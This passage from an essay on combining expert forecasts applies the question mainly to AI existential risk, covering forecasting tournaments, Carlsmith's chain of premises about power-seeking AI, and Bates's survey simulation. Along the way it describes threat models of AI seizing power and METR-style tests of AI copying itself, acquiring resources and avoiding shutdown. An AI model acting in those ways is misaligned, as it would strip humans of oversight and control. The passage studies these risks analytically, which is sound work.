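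LEAP's panellists also estimated the chance of passing a still lower threshold, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts usually give higher probabilities than superforecasters, but here the median superforecaster gave 70% and the median expert 62%.

Even "existential" varies in meaning. In the 2023 collaboration, AI taking control but leaving humanity alive and numerous would not count as an existential catastrophe. The most worried participant cut their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to that outcome, so the lower figure hardly reflects agreement with the sceptics.

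Readers also need to check what the respondents were estimating. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented predictions of how other panellists would answer as if they were probabilities of the outcome itself. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

### Are there really two peaks?

Rosenberg and colleagues published every participant's forecast, so it is possible to look for the two peaks directly:

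| Final forecast | Sceptics | Concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.1% to just under 1% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1% to just under 10% | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 10% or more | 0 | 9 | 9 |

On this scale, where each step is a factor of ten, the totals rise steadily with no dip in the middle. The highest sceptic, at 2%, is closer to the lowest concerned participant, at 2.4%, than to most other sceptics. On an ordinary percentage scale, however, 12 of the 22 forecasts are crowded below 5%, and a second, looser cluster lies between 30% and 35%.

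Neither version shows much about AI researchers in general, because the organisers picked people from the two ends and left out the middle. A survey of the whole field might show two peaks or a smooth spread, and the published medians and means from AI Impacts and LEAP fit both. The pooled 10% from these two groups is therefore not evidence that the profession has split in two.

### Different models or different dates?

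Two groups can reason from different models even if their answers overlap. The collaboration is unusually informative here because its organisers set out to test several explanations of the disagreement.

By the end of the study, members of each group could summarise the other side's best arguments much as that side would have put them, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, not to anything the sceptics had said.

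The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely to come. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They disagreed about what would follow. Sceptics thought that killing everybody is very hard, and that many things would have to go wrong in a short time for humanity to die out. They also distrusted long theoretical arguments that no real-world example supported. Concerned participants thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones.

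The two camps would respond differently to the same news. Both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 researchers would have a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If that happened, the median concerned participant's probability of catastrophe would drop from 25% to 2%. The median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%, because the sceptic never thought the risk depended on such a solution. Seismologists who disagree about characteristic earthquakes also draw different conclusions from a quiet fault.

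Organisers and participants looked for a question that events would settle by about 2030 and that would bring the camps together. They came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on 37 questions. The best question was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A typical pair of opponents started 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap to 21.5. Much of that small change would come from the concerned side becoming less worried if METR found nothing.

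The case for a simpler disagreement, about dates, comes from the longer horizons. Rosenberg and colleagues also collected forecasts of a broader set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, or median human well-being below 4 out of 10. Pooling the medians for several questions, with equal weights, gives:

| AI causes | Concerned | Sceptics | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
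| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 1.7% |
| Death of over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 17% | 6.4% |
| Any of the broader bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 21% | 17% |
| Any of the broader bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 35% | 35% |

The camps nearly agree by the last row, so the choice of rule no longer matters there. But they differ greatly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Averaging those two medians gives roughly 2248, which is about two centuries from either camp's median.

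The 2022 tournament offers a rough way to separate dates from the rest of the disagreement. In a survey afterwards, participants estimated the risk of human extinction on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, exists by 2070. Among those who replied, the medians were:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
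|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Agreeing on when AGI arrives would close only a modest part of the gap between the camps' probabilities of catastrophe this century. Extending the forecast by another hundred years closes much more of it. Both results would make sense if the superforecasters accept much of the danger but expect it to unfold slowly even after AGI exists. On that reading, the camps disagree partly about a number, the speed of events. The rest of the disagreement looks structural, especially the dispute over whether an argument about something unprecedented should count as evidence.

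### Who foresaw the progress?

The record on AI progress favours the experts. By mid-2025 events had settled four of the tournament's AI questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had put on what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of contest mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
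| Score reached on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The experts were less accurate on climate technology. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions settled by then.

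A more worried group did well at forecasting AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, three quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test (62% against an actual 82%) and how much three leading AI companies would earn a year ($16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion). But the survey had no sceptical group for comparison, and respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

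The more worried camp did not always expect faster progress, however. The collaboration's median sceptic gave a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would be responsible for solving a famous open problem in mathematics (the Collatz conjecture, a Hilbert problem or a Millennium Prize problem), while the median concerned participant gave 10%. On a looser question in 2025, whether AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, the median LEAP expert said 60%.

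Superforecasters have since caught up with the experts on AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median superforecaster expects that agreement in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had.

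Both groups' forecasts still lagged slightly behind AI progress. They expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. METR had already measured just over three hours by 8 May.

### Reweighting the camps on that record

Bayes' rule can turn the four results into new weights, as it did for the river models. Suppose the tournament's experts represent the concerned camp and its superforecasters the sceptics, and the two camps start with equal weight. Suppose also that the camp with the better understanding of AI progress understands AI risk better to the same degree. The MATH score, for instance, multiplies the odds on the concerned camp by 21.4 ÷ 9.3 = 2.3.

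| Treatment of the four results | Odds on the concerned camp | Its weight | Linear pool of 20% and 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 1 to 1 | 50% | 10% |
| One surprise, using the average probabilities | 2.5 to 1 | 72% | 14% |
| Four independent surprises | 65 to 1 | 98% | 20% |

The last row can't be right, because all four results have the same cause, language models improving faster than expected. The middle row is more reasonable, but it is sensitive to which results are counted. The median sceptic gave AI twice as high a chance of solving one of the famous mathematics problems by 2030 as the median concerned forecaster did, so counting such a solution as a further surprise would halve the odds and bring the pool back down to 11%.

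The larger weakness is the assumption that skill at short-run forecasting carries over to long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the short-run accuracy of the tournament's participants and their views on long-term risk. Since both camps in the collaboration expected powerful AI by 2100, its early arrival wouldn't show which camp is right about what happens next. Hazard analysts have the same difficulty when they use small earthquakes to test models of large ones.

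The tournament also rewarded participants for predicting the other forecasters' answers, and this test would favour the sceptics. Those who did best on it tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of AI experts gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for all AI experts. But that top fifth was only five people, and predicting colleagues' answers may just show familiarity with their social circle.

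The record on progress is better used to update each camp's own forecast before changing the weights. Fast progress makes early AGI more likely, and both groups said that early AGI would raise their estimates. If AGI by 2070 were certain, the superforecasters' extinction figure would rise from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. An equal-weight linear pool would rise from 1.1% to 3.5% without anyone deciding which group to trust.

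### Quoting one figure

On the tournament questions with known answers, the pooled median of all participants was more accurate than the typical individual by about one standard deviation, but it did not beat a simple extrapolation of past trends. A government also needs a single figure to calculate expected loss, and can use it to compare AI with other dangers. If an official has no view on which camp is right, treating the risk as zero because experts disagree is a worse mistake than using 10%.

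If both camps would support a measure, the decision doesn't depend on which of them is right about the probability, or on whether their forecasts are pooled with an arithmetic or a geometric average. In most of the tournament's surveys on how to divide extra money or researchers among global risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, despite their different probabilities. A sceptic in the collaboration wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity.

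The choice of pooling method can determine whether a drastic measure seems justified. Suppose a long halt to AI development were justified only if it removed an existential risk of at least 5%. The typical concerned participant would favour it and the typical sceptic would not. An adviser who reported the linear pool of 10% would be recommending the halt, and one who reported the logarithmic pool of 1.7% would be recommending against it, even though both gave the same two forecasts equal weight.

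## Does calculating AI risk step by step avoid the problem?

Some analysts estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by splitting it into a chain of events, estimating how likely each one is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the results. This shows where two people disagree as well as how much. But an analyst who pools many people's answers one step at a time can produce a combination of estimates that none of them holds, and the method still requires everyone to accept the same chain of events.

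### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known example is by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as research or strategy. The systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power would affect those plans. The argument has six premises about what happens by 2070:

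| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
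| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying is correct even if the steps influence one another, as long as each figure really does assume that the earlier premises are true.

Carlsmith treated the numbers as rough. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the overall figure to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the six premises.

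Readers can substitute their own numbers. Companies are now openly trying to build capable AI agents, so a reader today might treat the first two premises as nearly certain. With the other four unchanged, the result is 9.9%.

The chain also helps to locate disagreements. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares put the premises at 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. These quick guesses multiply to 69%, about 13 times Carlsmith's figure. The third premise, on the difficulty of building safe systems, and the fifth, on whether the damage would keep growing, together account for a factor of 5.3.

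### What happens when an analyst mixes the steps

Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps. Camp A gives each step a probability of 0.8 and camp B gives each 0.1, given that the earlier steps have happened. Camp A's risk is 0.8³, or 51%, and camp B's is 0.1³, or 0.1%. An equal-weight linear pool of the two is about 26%.

An analyst might instead collect the answers to each step separately and draw one at random for every step. There are eight equally likely combinations:

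| Steps taken from camp A | Number of combinations | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 51.2% |
| 2 | 3 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.8% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

The average is now 9%, and six of the eight combinations belong to neither camp.

For someone who thinks one of the camps is right but doesn't know which, 26% is the correct figure. That person should give the first step a probability of 45%. If it happens, camp A becomes more credible, because it thought the step eight times as likely as camp B did. Camp A's weight rises from 50% to 89%, so the second step has a probability of 72%. If that happens too, the third has a probability of 79%. Multiplying 0.45, 0.72 and 0.79 gives 26% again. Drawing each step separately amounts to using 45% all three times, which ignores the evidence from earlier steps about which camp is right.

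The error grows with the number of steps. With six steps and the same answers, multiplying the probabilities within each camp and then averaging the results gives 13%, while averaging the camps' answers at each step and then multiplying gives 0.8%.

Real estimates show the same effect. Carlsmith's and Soares's results average 37%, but averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying gives 23%. That is also the average result of the 64 chains one could build from their answers, and 62 of those chains belong to neither of them.

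As with drought and instability, mixing is reasonable if being right about one step has nothing to do with being right about another. Mixing can also raise the result. If one expert gives two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, both put the overall risk at 9%, but mixing their answers raises the average to 25%.

### Did a simulation dissolve the risk?

In 2022 the philanthropic Future Fund offered prizes for essays that would change its views on AI. It estimated a 15% risk of catastrophe if advanced AI arrived. In one entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argued for 1.6%.

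Bates surveyed 42 readers of three online forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. The survey adapted Carlsmith's premises. It assumed that advanced AI would be invented and added a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately use AI to wipe out humanity.

The simulation then built 5,000 artificial chains. For each one, it picked a respondent at random for each of the six questions, took that person's answer, and multiplied the six answers together. A chain can therefore combine steps from different people, as in the example of the two camps. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used this method in 2018 to study why humans see no alien civilisations.

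The median simulated risk was just under 3%, the arithmetic mean was 9.65%, and the geometric mean of the odds was 1.6%. About one in twenty of the simulated risks was 50% or more. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that people overestimate it because they don't see how much a low probability at one step reduces the product.

In reply to a question, Bates also multiplied each respondent's own answers together, which makes it possible to separate the effect of mixing from the effect of the average:

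| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own chain | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Mixed chains | 9.65% | 1.6% |

Mixing different respondents' answers cut the arithmetic mean by almost half, though some of that drop may reflect unanswered questions. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean had a much larger effect, dividing the result by more than seven even when each respondent's answers were kept together.

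Another reader pointed out that the simulation was unnecessary for the arithmetic mean. When the draws are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Bates checked and got 9.74%, nearly the same as the simulated figure.

### The critics and Bates's answers

Several critics argued that 1.6% could not be the probability of catastrophe even if the simulation was right. About 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%, so those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability.

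Another critic described a game in which the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. As with Tim's and Tom's coins, a sensible player would bet as if the chance were 25%, the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, which would lead the player to turn down good bets. Bates still slightly preferred the geometric mean but thought the argument over averages was secondary, because the essay's main point was about the whole distribution.

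This defence fails because mixing also changes the distribution. The chance that the risk is above 50% is one in two when the two camps are kept whole, but one in eight after mixing. A funder preparing separately for a safe world and a dangerous one, as Bates recommended, would then prepare too little for the dangerous one.

Critics also objected that people who are optimistic about one step tend to be optimistic about the others. Bates called this the strongest argument against applying the method to AI. But the correlations in the survey looked modest, and Bates thought an error of about 50% was tolerable when the estimates spanned several powers of ten. That seems fair for the geometric mean, which mixing changed only from 2.3% to 1.6%, but less so for the arithmetic mean.

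A few very low answers had a large effect. Only ten of the 42 respondents gave any step a probability below 10%. If one person gives very low answers to three steps, those answers appear in one chain in 42 when each respondent's answers are kept together, but in about one in 14 when different respondents' answers are mixed. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

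It is also unclear what the simulated "worlds" represent. An answer of 50%, like a weight in the Peach Bottom study, could mean that a step has even odds or that the respondent can't tell whether it is almost certain or almost impossible. The spread of the simulation therefore measures how much people's answers differ, which need not match the range of risks we might face.

In reply, Bates compared AI risk to a house that may have faulty wiring. If a careless electrician wired it, the chance of a fire is 50% a year, and otherwise it is 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring before paying for expensive insurance. This is a good argument for research, but it requires a probability for each possible world, and mixing the answers of people who disagree about how AI works doesn't provide one.

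### Is it the right chain?

The simulation varies the numbers but uses the same six questions every time, so it can't represent someone who thinks those are the wrong questions. Bates acknowledged this, describing the essay as a study of parameter uncertainty that left the model's structure for later. When a critic objected that a model with many routes to catastrophe would have produced much higher figures, Bates agreed to limit the claims to the particular catastrophe in the contest question.

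People who think the risk is high have two main complaints about Carlsmith's chain. The first is that it leaves out routes to disaster. Someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, even without strong incentives, or might use a safe one to set up a dictatorship. Careful companies might know how to make AI safe but lose their customers to careless ones. Carlsmith called the estimate a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios with power-seeking AI that don't fit all the premises. Deliberate misuse was outside the report's scope. In reply to Soares, Carlsmith doubted that the omitted routes made up more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI.

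The second complaint is that people treat linked steps as if they were independent. Soares noted that anyone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, so the answer depends mostly on the number of steps. At 50% each, six steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith had also written a three-premise version, which came to about 5%, like the longer one. The match is less reassuring because Carlsmith already knew the longer version's answer.

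Soares then wrote the argument the other way round, as a chain of conditions for survival:

1. Humanity has at least 20 years to prepare (50%).
2. Making AI safe turns out to be fairly easy (75%).
3. Researchers take the problem seriously and are competent at it (60%).

Together these give a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% risk of catastrophe. Soares offered the numbers only as an illustration. Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't strictly need all three, since a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem, for example. Likewise, the original chain is not the only way to reach a catastrophe. Whichever outcome the author writes as a chain tends to come out as unlikely.

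Soares and Carlsmith also discussed what could link the steps. Soares thought that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would usually be able to kill everyone, so the fifth premise would be nearly certain given the fourth. Carlsmith was sympathetic and had been thinking of raising his probability for the fifth. Other possible links were very fast progress and generally incompetent institutions. But Carlsmith saw no physical reason why AI should be harder to make safe if it arrives sooner. Those two predictions are linked because people from the same school of thought make both, much as the pessimist predicted both drought and instability.

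Sceptics doubt the chain for other reasons. Its third and fourth premises draw on the idea that AI systems with many different goals would all find power useful. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results meant to support this idea. A reader persuaded by Thorstad may reject the reasoning behind those premises altogether, and an average of other people's estimates for them doesn't represent that view.

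*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and questions whether any of the figures quoted in policy debates has a sound basis. Splitting one unsupported guess into six doesn't answer that objection. Carlsmith had a similar but milder worry, that detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong.

Uncertainty about a model's structure can easily matter more than uncertainty about its numbers. Suppose a reader gives Carlsmith's chain an 80% chance of being the right model and Soares's survival chain 20%. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 5.1% + 0.2 × 77.5%, or about 20%, and more than three quarters of it comes from Soares's chain, which the reader thinks is probably wrong. Resampling the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises would miss this contribution.

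Even reviewers who work with the same argument may divide it into different steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs Carlsmith's premises with its own claims and notes that they are closely related but not identical.

### Models with more than one route

The chain accounts for whether each step happens, but not for whether something else happens first. A sequel to the "Dissolving" essay used the same survey to model which would come first, an AI catastrophe, a lasting solution to AI safety, or an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic. It held the probability of each step at its average and varied only the dates. This change in structure alone cut the estimated risk from out-of-control AI by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%, because in some runs a safety solution or an unrelated disaster came first.

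The most ambitious attempt to map the rival views was the MTAIR project, which David Manheim introduced in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021). Its goal was to chart the main hypotheses in the debate, the points on which people disagree, and how these affect one another. It built on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The team planned to finish the map before asking experts for probabilities.

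*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the summary report, describes the map and a first version of software that can take probability estimates. The project showed how the disagreements were related, and Bates hoped it would eventually supply better numbers than a small survey could. Work reportedly stopped after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022.

A later thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, tries to make such models quicker to build by using language models and Bayesian networks. Its *Preface* credits the MTAIR team with showing that these arguments could be modelled formally, though doing so by hand was laborious. Its chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* uses Carlsmith's argument as the main example.

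A Bayesian network is a graph like the causal ones in the famine example, with a table of probabilities for each variable. It can include several routes to the same catastrophe, and one variable can influence many steps. Suppose the two camps with answers of 0.8 and 0.1 disagree only because camp A expects governments to respond badly to early accidents and camp B expects them to respond well. The analyst can add a variable for the government response, give each possibility a probability of one half, and make the probabilities of all three steps depend on it. The network then gives a 26% chance of catastrophe, the same as averaging the two camps' final probabilities. If governments respond badly to the first accidents, the estimate rises to 51%.

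This works because both camps would accept the new graph. If they can't agree on one, the analyst has to weight whole models, as with the incompatible accounts of famine. Faster software for drawing the networks doesn't help the analyst choose those weights.

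## What can be published in place of one pooled distribution?

Analysts who can't agree on one model can still report what each camp thinks, though each way of doing so has drawbacks. They can publish the pool with its parts labelled, replace it with a set of probabilities, or rank the possible answers by how confident the experts are in them.

### A pool with its parts labelled

The simplest report keeps the linear pool and adds what averaging leaves out. The analyst publishes each camp's distribution, the model behind it, the weights, and the pooled answer as a function of the weights. For the flood panel, with w as camp B's weight:

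- chance of more than 5 metres = 97.7% × w
- chance of 3 to 5 metres = 2.3%, whatever w is
- mean = 2 + 4w metres

The first line shows that the chance of a flood above 5 metres depends almost entirely on which river model is right. A reader who gives camp B a 20% chance of being right can work out that the chance of such a flood is about 20%. If new evidence arrives, the reader can revise the weight w by Bayes' rule, because each camp's forecasts are still available separately.

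A labelled report requires more from the experts, because each camp has to supply a complete, consistent set of answers, and many experts can't. For the 1996 sea-level study, such a report would have had about two hundred parts. The analyst also has to decide what counts as a camp. A reader has only one weight to vary when there are two camps, but four when there are five.

Good elicitation studies already publish some of what readers need. Thompson and colleagues say that standard practice is to release the results with the interview protocols, the experts' anonymised answers and any method used to combine them. Adding a model label to each expert's answers would show which model the expert used, which anonymised answers alone don't show. Livermore's label "AE5" kept one expert's answers separate without naming the expert.

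Labels can also record which assumptions the experts share. Suppose one expert says a dam will fail if there is heavy rain and a gate sticks, and another says it will fail if there is heavy rain and the spillway is blocked. Heavy rain, a stuck gate and a blocked spillway are independent and each has a probability of 50%, so each route to failure has a probability of 25%. A reader who saw only those two figures and treated the routes as independent would put the chance of at least one occurring at 44%. The correct figure is 37.5%, because both routes depend on the same rain. Tammet and colleagues use this kind of calculation for computer reasoning systems, and show that with three or more routes, combining the probabilities two at a time loses information that a list of the shared assumptions would keep.

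### Sets of probabilities

An analyst can also drop the weights and report a set of probabilities. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. The analyst could report just those three opinions, or their convex hull, which adds every weighted average of them and so contains every probability from 20% to 70%.

For the flood panel, the different reports look like this:

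| Report | Chance of more than 5 metres | Chance of 3 to 5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight linear pool | 48.9% | 2.3% |
| Plain set | almost 0, or 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Convex hull | anything from almost 0 to 97.7% | 2.3% |

The hull is the set of all distributions that the labelled pool can produce as its weights vary. It includes one that gives the 48.9% probability neither camp believes, but none that makes a flood of 3 to 5 metres likely.

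Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, defend the hull using the philosopher Isaac Levi's distinction between a consensus reached at the end of an inquiry, because the evidence has convinced people, and common ground from which to begin one. A single average is neither, since no evidence produced it and it goes beyond what the members agree on. The hull can serve as common ground because it rules out only what everyone rules out. Levi included the averages because he saw them as possible resolutions of the dispute, which nobody should exclude in advance.

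Sets also avoid the conflict over the order of steps. Both kinds of set have the marginalisation property and are externally Bayesian, while no single-valued pool has both properties unless it follows one expert. The climate panel's hull runs from 0.3 to 0.7. After the evidence that favours warming by four to one, it runs from 0.63 to 0.90, whether the analyst pools or updates first. The order does not matter because updating a weighted average of the experts' distributions gives a weighted average of their updated distributions, with different weights, and the hull contains every weighted average.

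### What sets do to independence

Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, consider two meteorologists who disagree about tomorrow's rain and about today's toss of a biased coin. Both are sure that the toss and the weather are independent.

| | Heads | Rain | Both | Heads × rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meteorologist One | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Meteorologist Two | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
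| Equal-weight average | 0.40 | 0.475 | 0.205 | 0.19 |

Averaging creates a link between coin and rain, as it did between drought and instability. The plain set doesn't, because it contains only the two original opinions. The hull contains the average, so it doesn't strictly preserve independence, but Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove that it preserves a weaker form. The hull's range for rain is 0.40 to 0.55 before the toss and stays the same if the coin lands heads, although the equal-weight average inside it rises from 0.475 to about 0.51.

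Elkin and Wheeler think a panel that used the average would behave absurdly, because it should be willing to pay to see the coin before forecasting the weather. But they also describe a case in which the experts should give up their shared belief in independence. Two urns have the same contents, either 99 red balls and one white or 99 white and one red. One expert is sure that both urns are mostly red, the other is sure that both are mostly white, and neither expects to be contradicted. Each initially treats draws from the two urns as independent. Once they discover their disagreement, a red ball from the first urn is strong evidence that the second is mostly red too. If the two experts are equally credible, it raises the chance of drawing red from the second urn from 50% to 98%. A set containing only their original opinions would leave out this dependence between the urns.

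The highest and lowest probabilities aren't enough to show what the experts agree on. Elkin and Wheeler add a second pair of meteorologists who give the same two probabilities for heads and the same two for rain as the first pair. One thinks heads makes rain more likely, and the other thinks less likely. The ranges for heads, for rain, and for rain given heads are identical for the two pairs, though only the first pair thinks the coin is irrelevant to rain. The analyst therefore needs to publish the experts' full distributions, as in a labelled pool.

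### Objections to sets

A set of probabilities can widen when evidence arrives, whichever way the evidence turns out. This is called dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains it with a fair coin whose faces have been painted over. Someone who knows whether a certain claim is true writes the true statement, either the claim or its denial, on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. Before the toss, everyone gives heads a probability of 50%. If the coin lands with the claim facing up, it has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. An expert who was 90% sure of the claim is now 90% sure of heads, and one who gave the claim 10% now gives heads 10%. If the denial lands facing up, their probabilities for heads are swapped. In both cases, the experts who agreed on 50% now range from 10% to 90%.

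Neither expert has made a mistake, although this looks like a failure to learn. An equal-weight linear pool of their new answers would still be 50%, which would not show that two people who agreed completely now disagree sharply. The wider range is the better report for someone who wants to see the camps. Gong and Meng's *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) points out that the same set can dilate under one updating rule and not under another.

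A more serious problem is that a set can fail to learn which camp is right. The encyclopedia calls this belief inertia. If a set includes every probability from 0 to 1 for a hypothesis, it generally still does after any evidence that doesn't settle the matter outright. The hull of the flood camps is in this position, because it allows every weight on camp B. Suppose the analyst instead allows only weights between 20% and 80%, and the camps' models give the river a 10% and a 30% chance of passing the low marker each year:

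| Years above the marker | Chance of more than 5 metres, any weight | Same chance, starting weights of 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before any records | 0 to 97.7% | 20% to 78% |
| 3 out of 10 | 0 to 97.7% | 53% to 93% |
| 30 out of 100 | 0 to 97.7% | 97.7% |

The last column shows the kind of convergence that Stewart and Nielsen (2018) study, in which evidence shrinks a set towards a single probability. But the analyst had to choose the limits of 20% and 80%, which requires some of the judgment about weights that using a set was meant to avoid.

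The most extreme experts also set the bounds. In the 2023 AI collaboration, a range covering all 22 final forecasts would run from 0.0001% to 55%. That range depends on only two people's forecasts and would be the same wherever the other twenty fell within it. Elkin and Pettigrew add that an expert who knows how the organiser will pool can stretch the range almost to 0 or 1 by giving an extreme answer, and that neither kind of set can give that expert less weight.

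The statistician Robert Nau objected that when sets are combined this way, each new opinion can only widen the result, although consulting more people should sometimes make it more precise. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that a larger group naturally has less common ground, and that research, not pooling, should reduce the uncertainty. That is a fair answer for scientists planning a joint study, but it is less helpful to a coastal planner who wants a summary of what scientists currently think.

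Finally, a set may not settle what to do, because the best option can differ from one distribution in it to another. Genest and Zidek wondered in 1986 how such a set could be used "at the end of the day". Defenders say the set accurately shows that the question is unresolved, and that separate decision rules exist for acting on it. The choice between the two kinds of set also matters, because Kyburg and Pittarelli show in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (1992) that some choices are acceptable under the convex hull but not under the experts' own probabilities.

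Recent work extends the use of sets to experts who can't give precise probabilities. Scoring rules normally reward experts for honestly reporting a single distribution. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) adapts them to forecasts stated as sets, which would suit scientists like the five in the climate study whose bets didn't fit any single distribution. *Radical pooling and imprecise probabilities* addresses a harder case, in which the experts disagree about what the possibilities are. It proposes that they suspend judgment on that question. A panel of seismologists might need this if some members deny that a fault has a characteristic earthquake.

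### Ranking answers by confidence

The decision theorist Brian Hill proposed a report that lies between a single estimate and a wide set. The expert gives a series of ranges, each inside the next, and is more confident that the wider ones contain the truth. For example, an expert might think with low confidence that an event has a probability of exactly 1%, and with high confidence that the probability is no more than 5%. The confidence levels have an order but no numbers, so nobody has to say how much more confident "high" is than "medium". Richard Bradley developed an equivalent version.

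Such a ranking separates an estimate from the strength of the evidence for it. For example, new records of small earthquakes might make a seismologist more confident in a model without changing its forecast. The IPCC similarly has separate scales for confidence and likelihood. The argument against using weights instead is that people who struggle to give a precise probability for an event will also struggle to give one that a model is right.

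Zanetti applies the idea to MPS19, the Italian seismic hazard model, which combines 11 models of earthquake rates. The developers set each model's weight by multiplying a weight based on its performance in tests by one based on expert judgment. For earthquakes of magnitude 4.5, the models' estimates run from about 3 to 17 a year across Italy, and the weighted average is about 5.7. The developers represent their uncertainty with a distribution over roughly 4 to 8.

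The two models that the experts rated highest had almost equal scores. One gives about 4.75 earthquakes a year and the other about 6.1. If the experts trust them equally, Zanetti argues, the panel should report high confidence that the rate is close to one of those two figures, and less confidence that it is close to a figure between them, such as 5.4.

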